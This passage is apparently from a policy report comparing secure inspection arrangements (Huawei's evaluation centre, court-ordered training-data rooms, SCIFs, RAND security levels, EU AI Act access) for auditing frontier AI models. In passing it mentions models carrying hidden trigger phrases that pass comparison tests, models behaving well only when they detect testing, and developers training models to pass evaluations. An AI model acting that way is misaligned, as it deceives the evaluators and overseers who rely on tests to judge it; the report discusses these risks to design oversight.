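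Even matching weights would not prove that the model in the enclave behaves like the one the public uses. The public reaches the model through hidden instructions and filters that can change its answers. The company may also round off the weights to save computing power, send some questions to a smaller model, or replace the model next week. The enclave may deliberately offer a version without the refusal training that the public version has.

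A researcher could give the same prompts to the model in the room and the public service, then compare the answers. A large difference would suggest that the models are not the same. Similar answers would be weaker evidence that they match, since chatbot output is usually partly random and a version with a hidden trigger phrase could easily pass the test.

The training data and training code are the closer equivalent of Huawei's source code. Checking that they produced a given set of weights would require repeating the training, which is extremely expensive for a frontier model and may not give exactly the same weights. It is therefore much easier for an enclave to guarantee that researchers are studying the right model than to show them where it came from.

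### After the ban

In January 2020 Britain still planned to keep some Huawei equipment and rely partly on the centre to manage the risk. In May American sanctions restricted Huawei's access to chips designed or made with American technology, so Huawei had to change its suppliers and manufacturing. As a result, NCSC concluded that its strategy for managing the risk was no longer suitable. In July the government told operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and in October 2022 it made this a legal requirement for 35 operators.

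The UK government used the inspectors' findings to justify the ban, though they were not its immediate cause. Its *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* cites the board's reports from 2018 to 2021. Huawei complained that it faced more scrutiny than other suppliers and that the government could not show Huawei's products were worse than theirs. The centre could not make that comparison because it examined only Huawei's products. An AI developer might conclude that if it admits inspectors and its rivals don't, it may look worse simply because it was inspected.

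The sanctions also affected the centre, which belonged to a Huawei company on the American trade blacklist. On 1 November 2020 it moved to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly.

The centre stayed open because the ban covers 5G and Huawei equipment remains in other networks. Under the 2022 order, operators may use this equipment only after an evaluation through the centre or a substitute that the government chooses. Most software updates also need an evaluation first. *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a page on the company-data site CorpSignals, lists the business as active, with a filing from December 2025.

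The government has published no annual report on the centre's work since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, which attributes that decision to the then culture secretary, Nadine Dorries. The public therefore can't tell whether Huawei kept its promise about matching builds.

### Reading rooms at Microsoft and Kaspersky

Other companies offer governments a lighter form of inspection. Microsoft has shown source code to governments since 2003 and runs Transparency Centers in several countries. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its first such center in Zurich in 2018, after the US government banned its software from federal computers. Approved visitors read the code on the company's premises. Kaspersky also offers to rebuild its software in front of them so they can compare it with the public version.

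Critics object that viewing code is not the same as testing it. A visitor with a few days can't read millions of lines, let alone learn how the program behaves under attack. The record in Banbury supports them. About 40 specialists worked there full time, with their own tools and copies of operators' networks, and were still finding serious flaws after a decade.

Even a thorough test would not answer every objection to a supplier. When the United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024, it argued that Russia could force the company to misuse its access to customers' computers, including through later updates.

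## Court-ordered inspection rooms for source code and AI training data

Microsoft and Kaspersky chose to show their code to governments, but an American court can order a company to show its secrets to the people suing it. Judges and lawyers worked out the rules for these inspections in patent and trade-secret cases, and in 2024 they applied them to OpenAI's training data.

### Reading a rival's code

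During discovery, the pretrial stage of a US civil lawsuit, each side has to give the other the relevant evidence it holds. Suppose a small software firm accuses a phone maker of copying its patented method for compressing video. Any proof would be in the phone maker's source code. The firm needs that code to make its case, but if its engineers read it, they will also learn what else their rival does with video.

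Courts deal with this through a protective order, which sets out who may see which evidence and what they may do with it. The two sides usually negotiate the terms and the judge approves them. The *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information* is a template from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley. Under it, the phone maker can mark its most sensitive material "attorneys' eyes only". The opposing firm's outside lawyers and approved experts may then read the material, but its engineers and executives may not, even though the firm is paying for the investigation.

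The template bars experts who have worked, now work or are likely to work for either side or a competitor. The firm's lawyers must send the phone maker the expert's name, CV and current employer, and a list of everyone who has paid for her work in the field over the past five years. The phone maker has 14 days to object. If it objects and talks fail, the firm can ask the judge to admit her, and the phone maker must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the firm's need. In AI, a ban on anyone who has ever worked for a competitor would exclude many of the best-qualified people, because researchers often move between the leading companies.

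The expert reads the code on a computer with no internet or network connection, in a secured room, typically at the office of the phone maker's lawyers. The phone maker may watch her, but only to make sure she doesn't copy anything. She can ask for paper copies of limited portions of the code that she needs for court documents, but not just because paper is easier to read. If the phone maker thinks she has asked for too much, her side has to justify the request.

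An expert who inspects source code will remember what she read. An optional clause in the template therefore bars anyone who has seen the most sensitive material from helping to write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. Without it, an expert could draft a patent aimed at a product whose code she had just studied. An AI enclave could use a similar rule to reduce the risk that visitors will rebuild a company's training methods from memory.

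Judges also settle small disagreements about the inspection room. In a 2013 case described in eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, the court let Apple require its opponent's reviewers to read code and take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. It also approved a ban on mobile phones, with Apple promising to provide a landline, and refused to let the reviewers make electronic copies.

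### The authors' visit to OpenAI

Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates, Paul Tremblay and other authors sued OpenAI in California for training its models on their books without permission. Their experts needed to search the training data to prove that the books had been used. In autumn 2024 a magistrate judge adopted inspection terms that both sides had agreed on, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Futurism reported that this was the first time OpenAI had let outsiders view the data.

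The terms closely followed the practice for source code. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), which quotes the court filing, says the experts would work at OpenAI's San Francisco office on a computer with no internet or network access. Each visitor had to show identification and sign a visitor's log and a non-disclosure agreement. Visitors could take notes by hand or on a computer that OpenAI provided, but could not copy any training data into them. TechStory reported that visitors had to leave their phones, cameras and own computers outside, and that OpenAI's representatives supervised the transfer of notes to another device at the end of each day.

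Anthropic agreed to similar terms in February 2025 with authors who were suing it. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) also called for a secure room and a computer without outside access, and required Anthropic to supply a directory of the data.

Courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over data, not just allow visitors to inspect it. In January 2025, the court in the authors' case ordered OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce* (2025). The two sides had to file an updated security protocol for the dataset under seal, so the public can't judge how well it protects the data.

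### Searching hundreds of terabytes

The New York Times, the Daily News and several other newspapers sued OpenAI in New York, and their inspection terms are public in full. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024) gave the newspapers' experts a secured laptop connected to a larger computer that held the data. This setup is closer to the Census Bureau's terminals than to a stand-alone machine. It was chosen because of the amount of data, which OpenAI put at several hundred terabytes. One terabyte can hold the plain text of about a million books.

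The room was open from 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, but with notice the experts' programs could run around the clock. OpenAI could watch the experts only from outside the room, and had to provide an unmonitored room nearby with internet access. The experts' notes could record how many matches a search found or how close they were, but not the matching text.

To take out an extract, the experts saved it in a folder called "Print Request", along with the file name and line numbers. OpenAI then had to release it or explain its objection. The order set time limits for most steps:

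| What the newspapers wanted | Time limit |
|---|---|
| To inspect the data | Five days' notice |
| To bring in a new person | Name given five business days ahead |
| To install their own software | Software supplied seven days ahead |
| To take out an extract | OpenAI answers within seven business days |
| To contest a refusal | The two sides talk within three business days, then the newspapers can go to the judge |

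An economist at a Census data centre must allow at least six weeks for review of her results. OpenAI's review could be faster because its lawyers mainly checked whether an extract was too long or served no permitted purpose. They did not have to work out what someone might deduce from it. The extract also remained confidential after it left the room.

The searches began in October 2024. The newspapers complained to the judge about nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had shut down searches in progress and refused or delayed some of the software they wanted. By November 1, the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room. They had found millions of the newspapers' works in the data and did not know how many more there were.

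OpenAI blamed the newspapers' consultants for most of this, saying their badly formed searches had overwhelmed the file system. It said it had installed hundreds of tools for them, and that they had also requested hundreds of irrelevant ones, including some that did not exist.

The two sides also disagreed about who should do the searching. The newspapers wanted the judge to make OpenAI state which of their works it had used, arguing that OpenAI had chosen to copy them. OpenAI replied that it couldn't easily pick out particular articles, and that the request amounted to almost 500 million separate questions. It had offered to run some of the searches.

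### The search results that OpenAI erased

OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines for their searches. On November 14, 2024, its engineers erased all the newspapers' programs and search results from one of them, the newspapers told the judge in a letter quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The newspapers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate.

Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names. The newspapers said this made the recovered data useless for showing where their articles appeared in the training data. They said the legal team had spent more than 150 hours gathering the material. *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) puts the loss at a week's worth of search results.

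OpenAI disputed this account. Its lawyers said the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, and that this change had removed the folders and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage. By late November the two sides disagreed over whether OpenAI had deleted evidence or only reformatted it in a way that let the newspapers repeat their searches, according to *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (Mealey's, 2024).

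Even by OpenAI's own account, its engineers made a change on a machine it controlled, and the newspapers lost work. The rules prevented the newspapers from taking their results with them, so any backup would also have had to stay on OpenAI's computers. The October order did not mention backups. Under the closest clause, OpenAI was not responsible for anything visitors left in the room overnight.

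The judge does not appear to have ruled on who was to blame. She approved another agreed inspection protocol the following March, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang issues Stipulated Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025).

### From training data to chat logs

In April 2025 a judicial panel moved pretrial work in the authors' case and other cases against OpenAI to the New York court (Law360, *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*). By July, Tremblay and the Authors Guild were among the plaintiffs in one combined class action (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits*, 2025).

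By then the plaintiffs were also seeking logs of ChatGPT's conversations with users, which might show it reproducing their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). In October, the two sides agreed to end that continuing duty (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025).

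The newspapers then sought a sample of 20 million logs. In a letter that November, OpenAI (2025) offered to find the potentially relevant ones itself, partly by looking for runs of words that matched the newspapers' articles. Who runs the search matters because word matching alone would miss a conversation in which ChatGPT had closely paraphrased an article. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample and refused to reconsider. She later ordered it to give the same logs to the authors, according to OpenAI's December 2025 objection. The district judge upheld her decision in January 2026.

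A visitor can also inspect only what the host has kept. OpenAI had deleted datasets made from pirated books before the lawsuits. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports a ruling that OpenAI had to produce its communications with in-house lawyers about why it deleted them, although such communications are normally privileged.

The lawsuits were still going in July 2026, when the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

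None of these orders gave the plaintiffs a model's weights. The 2024 inspection order covers only the data used to train OpenAI's models. Debevoise reports that the court in the Times case also allowed discovery of ChatGPT's source code in a secure room without internet access, but the source code is separate from the weights. No American court appears to have ordered a developer to give an opponent access to a frontier model's weights. Copyright plaintiffs need the weights less than safety researchers do, since they mainly want to know what data the model was trained on and what it outputs.

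### What a judge can settle

A company that invites researchers in can leave many practical matters vague, because the researchers can complain only to the company. The court order in the newspapers' case settled several of these matters in writing.

The order required OpenAI to provide the computer and tools "sufficient for viewing and searching" the data. The newspapers paid for any further software, and OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse to install it. This fits the usual American practice, in which the party with the evidence pays to produce it unless a judge shifts some of the cost to the other side.

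But the order did not specify how much computing power was sufficient, and within a month the newspapers were complaining of bottlenecks. An agreement for an AI enclave could avoid some of that argument by setting the number of processors and the hours visitors can use them. It should also specify who backs up the visitors' work, and give them extra time if the host destroys it.

The more important difference is that neither side chose the judge or could ignore her. The parties wrote most of the inspection terms themselves, but each knew she could impose terms if they failed to agree. A company running its own enclave faces no such pressure, and if its contract also lets it redact reports, it can win a dispute by refusing to compromise.

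Going to a judge is slow, though. The order gave OpenAI and the newspapers deadlines but set none for the court. The dispute over the chat logs took about two months from the first order to the district judge's decision. A visiting researcher may have only a few weeks with a model, so an enclave would probably need an independent referee who can rule within days.

### One lawsuit at a time

Inspection in a lawsuit also has a much narrower purpose than research. Under the California template, visitors may use what they learn only for that case, and they must keep it secret even after the case ends. If an expert searching the training data for newspaper articles found instructions for making a nerve agent, she could not write a paper about it.

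Some findings become public. The template does not automatically entitle anyone to file documents under seal, and evidence can be disclosed at trial. The newspapers claimed in an open letter to the court that they had found millions of their works. But other researchers can't check this claim because they can't see the data or the detailed results.

The law also gives access only to people with a claim to pursue. An author can sue over a copied book, but a researcher can't sue just to find out whether a model deceives its users. Those who get access look for evidence that will help their side win and have little reason to record anything else.

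Inspection rooms and research enclaves also protect different kinds of secrets. An expert who smuggled ten pages of training text out of an inspection room would have only a tiny part of the whole. Researchers studying a model's internals need to take out measurements, and enough of these can help someone reconstruct the weights. A lawyer checking whether an extract is too long would not notice this risk.

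## Classified facilities and frontier models

Some secrets, such as the design of a nuclear weapon and perhaps a model's weights, remain dangerous after a leak even if courts punish the leaker. US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence only in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building that a government official has accredited for the purpose. Some AI safety researchers want to use similar facilities for audits of AI companies. Several frontier models have already been placed in classified settings, though for reasons other than audits.

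### How a SCIF gets its accreditation

The Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 705 in 2010, and detailed technical specifications go with it. A defence contractor that wants to turn an office into a SCIF needs a government agency to sponsor the facility, because a company can't get accreditation on its own. The contractor then writes a plan to keep the building work secure, so that nobody hides a microphone in a wall. The agency's accrediting official has to approve the plan before construction starts.

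The walls must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, past any suspended panels. Someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but must not be able to understand it, and rooms with loudspeakers need better soundproofing. Large air ducts need bars. Computers and cables give off faint radio signals that can reveal the data they handle, so a specialist decides whether the site needs shielding, such as metal foil in the walls.

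The finished SCIF has alarms, a controlled entrance and a log of visitors. People normally leave phones and smartwatches outside. The official inspects the site against a long checklist before accrediting it. The official must then have it inspected again at least every five years, or sooner after building work or a security lapse. The facility's own staff also inspect it every year.

### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

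A researcher needs an agency or an employer with government work to sponsor her for a security clearance, and she must be a US citizen, with narrow exceptions. She fills in a long questionnaire about her past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. For a top secret clearance, investigators check the answers against records and interview her and people who know her. An official then decides whether to trust her. In 2025 the process typically took about eight months.

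Even then, whoever holds the information must agree that her work requires it, a rule called need-to-know. The most sensitive subjects are divided into compartments, each with its own list of approved people, and she has to be admitted to each one separately.

Compartments would be awkward for research on AI models. A researcher who finds that a model lies about its reasoning will want to know whether something in the training data caused this. If the weights and the training data were in different compartments, she would have to stop and apply for access to the data, and the person deciding might not see why she needed it.

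### The weights in the briefcases

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design center in New Mexico. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft on the installation, and scientists from two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised to review uses selectively and to provide advice from its researchers with security clearances.

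That May, an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases contained the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. From then on, a government machine with no internet connection held a working copy of the model. OpenAI normally runs its closed models on servers where it can monitor their use, and it presumably gave up most of that control here.

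Scientists first used the model for many kinds of research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says that by the end of August it had moved Venado to a classified network for national security work, including studies of how plutonium ages. The move cut off several research projects. Vox reports that this was a big reason for planning two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret science.

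Los Alamos is the clearest case of a developer letting a closed model's weights leave its control for a guarded site. But the scientists there use o3 as a tool, typing questions much as the public does with ChatGPT. Nothing in OpenAI's or the laboratory's announcement indicates that anyone is studying the model's internals. According to a timeline from OpenAI, the laboratory published a report on an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, in October 2024, but that was before the installation.

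The case also shows how quickly a sealed copy becomes outdated. The laboratory announced in late August that Venado was running OpenAI's "latest" reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. Los Alamos probably needs another delivery to get a new model, while customers on the internet get it the day it comes out.

### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has come closer to studying a model in a classified setting. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's Claude would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic couldn't properly test this alone, because judging whether an answer is dangerously accurate requires classified knowledge.

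NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous answers from Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business. It believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company has not said publicly who controlled that copy of the weights.

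Anthropic did not publish what the testers found, so the public can't tell whether Claude revealed anything useful to a weapon builder, or whether the newer model was worse than the older one. This secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of the dangerous answers might help someone build a bomb.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA used the tests to write a list of signs that a conversation might be about weapons, and kept the list's classification level low enough to share it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. To test the classifier without handing over users' conversations, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

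In testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct, which implies that about three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In real use almost all conversations are harmless, so the test was a weak guide to how often false alarms would occur. When Anthropic tried the classifier on real conversations, it did raise some false alarms. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing events. A second program, which summarised flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless.

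An AI enclave could copy this arrangement, in which cleared staff saw the dangerous details and then wrote something less sensitive that outsiders could use. But Anthropic and NNSA chose both what to share and what to publish, so outsiders have to trust them about the rest.

The arrangement also depended on good relations with the government. Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Energy Department began reviewing its contracts with the company. A similar dispute could end a research programme that exists only inside a government facility, regardless of the programme's findings.

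### RAND's five security levels

A guarded room needs a level of protection that matches whoever might attack it. The usual scale for model weights comes from RAND, an American research institute, which set out five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*:

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders.
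- SL4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies.
- SL5 should stop those agencies even when the weights are one of their top priorities.

In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (*Security*, 2025) estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American companies to have the option of SL5, and said that reaching it would be a huge infrastructure project requiring government help. The estimate was informal, since companies don't publish their levels, and it is now a year and a half old.

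RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 design for data centres that run already trained models, which is called inference. RAND thinks these centres could be built today with proven technology and recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects. It accepts that their restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

The restrictions would matter less to someone who only needs a model's answers. NNSA's testers could probably have done much of their work in such a centre. A researcher studying how the model produces its answers would have a harder time, because she wants access to the parts the design seals off.

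The design divides the computer system into strictly separated parts, so that an attacker who breaks into one can't easily reach the weights in another. The programs that pass messages between the parts have been mathematically proven to follow their rules. This works well for short questions and answers. But a researcher who wants the model's activations needs a large stream of numbers from the most protected part, and enough of those numbers can reveal the weights.

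Classified facilities can move data over one-way links called data diodes. A simple version is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back along it. A researcher could presumably send in an experiment over one link and receive an approved result over another. She probably couldn't look at a strange result, change a line of code and run the experiment again a minute later, as researchers ordinarily do.

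Fixed software would hinder her work the most. A system that runs fewer programs and changes them less often gives attackers fewer openings. But researchers who study model internals write new tools all the time, often for a single experiment. In the newspapers' lawsuit, OpenAI said it had installed hundreds of tools just for searching text. If every new tool needed a security review, and some needed a new mathematical proof, a project of a few weeks might have time for only one experiment.

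Restricted entry is a smaller problem. It would mean travel, appointments and probably an escort, much as at a Census data centre. The researcher would lose time but could still do the same experiments once inside.

### Copying the SCIF for audits

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed that outside auditors should examine AI models in SCIFs. Their main example was a leak from Mistral, a French AI company, in January 2024. Mistral had shared a model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. Black-box access would prevent such leaks, but they thought it was too shallow for audits. In a SCIF, auditors could have access to the weights but would find it hard to take them out of the facility.

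They suggested putting SCIFs in universities and cities with many AI companies, or sharing existing ones. As a milder option, auditors could connect to the company's computers from locked-down laptops with no USB ports or other ways to copy data. An auditor could still photograph the screen, but stealing a model that way would be very slow.

Volkov and colleagues expected SCIFs to be cheap for the protection they give, but they left the costs for later work. They also didn't know how much slower auditors would work in one, and mentioned figures from 20% to a factor of ten. At a factor of ten, a two-week audit would take 20 weeks. The SCIF would also need powerful computers or a secure connection to them.

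Another problem with sharing an existing SCIF is that it probably holds someone else's secrets, which a frontier model may be good at finding. In June 2026 a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, during tests with intelligence agencies (Finley 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them that quickly. Even so, a room for studying such a model should probably have its own network and contain no other sensitive material. Thiergart makes the related point that companies should treat their own models as possible insider threats.

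A more detailed plan comes from Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They divide auditors into two tiers. Generalists read policies and financial records on ordinary company systems. Technical evaluators can examine weights, security incidents and tests for dangerous abilities, but only in a "clean room" that has no outside network and lets no data out. It would have these controls:

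| Control | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Technical | Provide a remote desktop on a separate network, allow only listed model interfaces, and block copying and pasting, external drives and screen capture |
| Physical | Require work in a SCIF at its headquarters for the most sensitive material, such as the keys that decrypt the weights |
| Monitoring | Log everything evaluators do, apart from their passwords |
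| Evidence | Keep records of who has viewed or changed the data, to a recognised legal standard |

Most of the plan resembles the Census Bureau's terminals, and only the most sensitive material needs a SCIF. That seems sensible, because securing every audit room against a spy agency would be expensive and most audits don't touch the decryption keys. The plan is less clear about deep technical work. Evaluators are supposed to be able to examine the weights, but if they can use only listed interfaces, the company decides in advance which experiments they can run.

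The clean room is also for auditors who report to the company's board. They may come from an outside firm, but they work for the company and have no right to publish. An enclave for independent researchers could use the same controls, but it would need a separate agreement about what the researchers can say afterwards.

### Walls without clearances

Using SCIFs for AI research could mean that a company copies their walls, locks and device bans, or that the government brings the research into its system for classified information. Directive 705 covers only certain classified intelligence, and a commercial model's weights are normally a trade secret, so a company can build an equally strong room without an accrediting official's approval or anyone holding a clearance. Most of the objections apply to the second approach.

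One drawback of classified facilities is that entry is slow. Thiergart thinks US clearance processes take too long to be workable for the AI industry. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, two could appear while a researcher waited eight months for a top secret clearance. A standing group of already cleared researchers would avoid the wait, but it would leave out anyone without a clearance who turned out to have the right expertise for a new problem.

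Clearances would also exclude most foreigners. Thiergart reports that a very high proportion of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and that some may be impossible to replace. It would be odd to bar foreign researchers from a room for studying a model that foreign employees helped build.

Government classification makes sense for NNSA's nuclear tests, because publishing the details could help a weapon builder. It makes much less sense for most safety research. If a researcher discovers that a model behaves well only when it detects signs of testing, other researchers and the people who rely on the model need to know. Publishing that finding would not reveal the model's weights, but an agency that had classified the whole project could still keep the finding secret.

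Any secure room, even one that doesn't require clearances, has to control new software, because a malicious program could alter the model or hide stolen data among the results. RAND's solution is to allow very little new software, which suits a centre that provides the same service every day. A research enclave could instead let visitors bring in almost any program over a one-way link, run it on a separate copy of the model, and erase the machine afterwards. A malicious program could then harm only that copy, and could get data out only through the results the researcher asked to take away.

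## Access by legal right in the European Union

Outside a lawsuit, a researcher normally needs the developer's permission to look inside a model. Two European Union laws provide access without requiring the company's consent. The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest online platforms. The AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, examine AI models itself.

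### How a researcher becomes "vetted"

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), vetted researchers can request data from these services to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections.

Vetted status covers one project and has seven conditions. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, and be able to keep the data secure. She must also show that she needs the data and the time she asks for. The project must help people understand systemic risks, and she must promise to publish the results free of charge. Unlike an economist at a Census data centre, she doesn't have to show that her work would benefit whoever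 holds the data.

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator that enforces the DSA. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base decides on researchers' applications. For TikTok and many other platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. TikTok doesn't accept applications directly, according to its *Vetted researcher data access*.

If the coordinator approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The coordinator rules on the objection within another 15 days. An AI developer could call almost anything about its models a trade secret, so it matters that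 a regulator decides whether the objection is justified.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) adds the practical rules. The coordinator, not the platform, decides how the researcher gets access. It can require a secure processing environment, which Van Bael & Bellis' *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025) describes as either physical or virtual. The environment's operator must log each user's access, limit users to the approved data and provide enough computing power for the project. A coordinator could therefore require a researcher to work in a guarded room much like a Census data centre.

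### Forty-nine applications

The vetting rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). A team at two Dutch universities had applied the day before, as soon as the application portal opened. They wanted to study whether hidden advertising and paid live streams on TikTok had unfairly helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public data that were hard to collect and internal data, including records of reported posts and TikTok's guidelines for its moderators.

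The Irish regulator turned them down 114 days later. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that they failed five of the seven conditions. They had not proved their independence from commercial interests, shown that their security was good enough, justified the data and time they wanted, or explained what they could publish without exposing personal data. They also failed to prove that they were researchers, because they had submitted documents in a language the regulator doesn't work in.

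Goanta and Iamnitchi had first applied to the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch law to govern the decision. But the coordinator gave only a non-binding opinion, and the decision fell under Irish law. Their security plan had met the standards of successful grant applications, which were evidently lower than those for data access. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security officers from the start.

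By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said on 20 May that nobody had yet obtained any data. The official thought the process was improving as regulators published more guidance. An AI version of this process would have to be faster, because a new model could appear before the regulator had decided on an application.

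The Commission's disputes with platforms have mostly concerned a separate duty to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had breached this duty, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). It has also fined X and accepted binding promises from the shopping site AliExpress. Platforms' objections to sharing confidential data remain largely untested.

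### Article 92 and the weights

The AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers over AI developers, but gives independent researchers no equivalent of the DSA's vetting process. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the law or to investigate systemic risks. For a compliance check, it must first ask the company for information and find the answers insufficient. A formal alert from the Commission's scientific panel, a group of outside experts, can prompt an investigation of systemic risks. The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

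Article 92 allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which a program sends prompts and receives answers. The article does not mention weights, so a company could have argued that it had to provide only API access and some source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, is much more specific. The Commission can request the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can also request every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company must not impose technical or other limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum connection speeds.

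In most secure enclaves, the host monitors the researchers. In the European Union, however, the Commission can order the company to switch off logging of an evaluation, but only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This makes it harder for the company to learn what the evaluators are testing and train the model to pass. But the same logs could reveal an evaluator stealing the model's weights, so the Commission would presumably need to keep its own logs.

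Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the list of access types, which was already in the draft, because it would reduce the risk of long legal battles. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, and also asked for several changes. The Commission adopted few of them:

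| What Uuk wanted | What the final regulation provides |
|---|---|
| Experts declare their interests | Required |
| Experts can't join an AI company for 12 months afterwards | No such ban |
| Evaluations last longer for complex or risky models | No rule on length |
| Evaluators get versions with and without safety training | Neither version named, though employee-level access could include both |
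| The Commission publishes a summary of its findings | No such duty |

The lack of a duty to publish matters most to outside researchers. Appointed experts must keep business secrets and other sensitive information confidential. If they found that a model hid its intentions, the Commission could act on the finding without telling the public how the experts had reached it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine them for refusing access. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

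The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists further powers to order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict or withdraw a model. But the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if the discussions fail. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible for these powers had only 36 people when they took effect.

### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

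Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

A signatory promises to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The company is exempt if it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early for suitable evaluators and finds none. Once the model is on the market, the company must give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safety restrictions.

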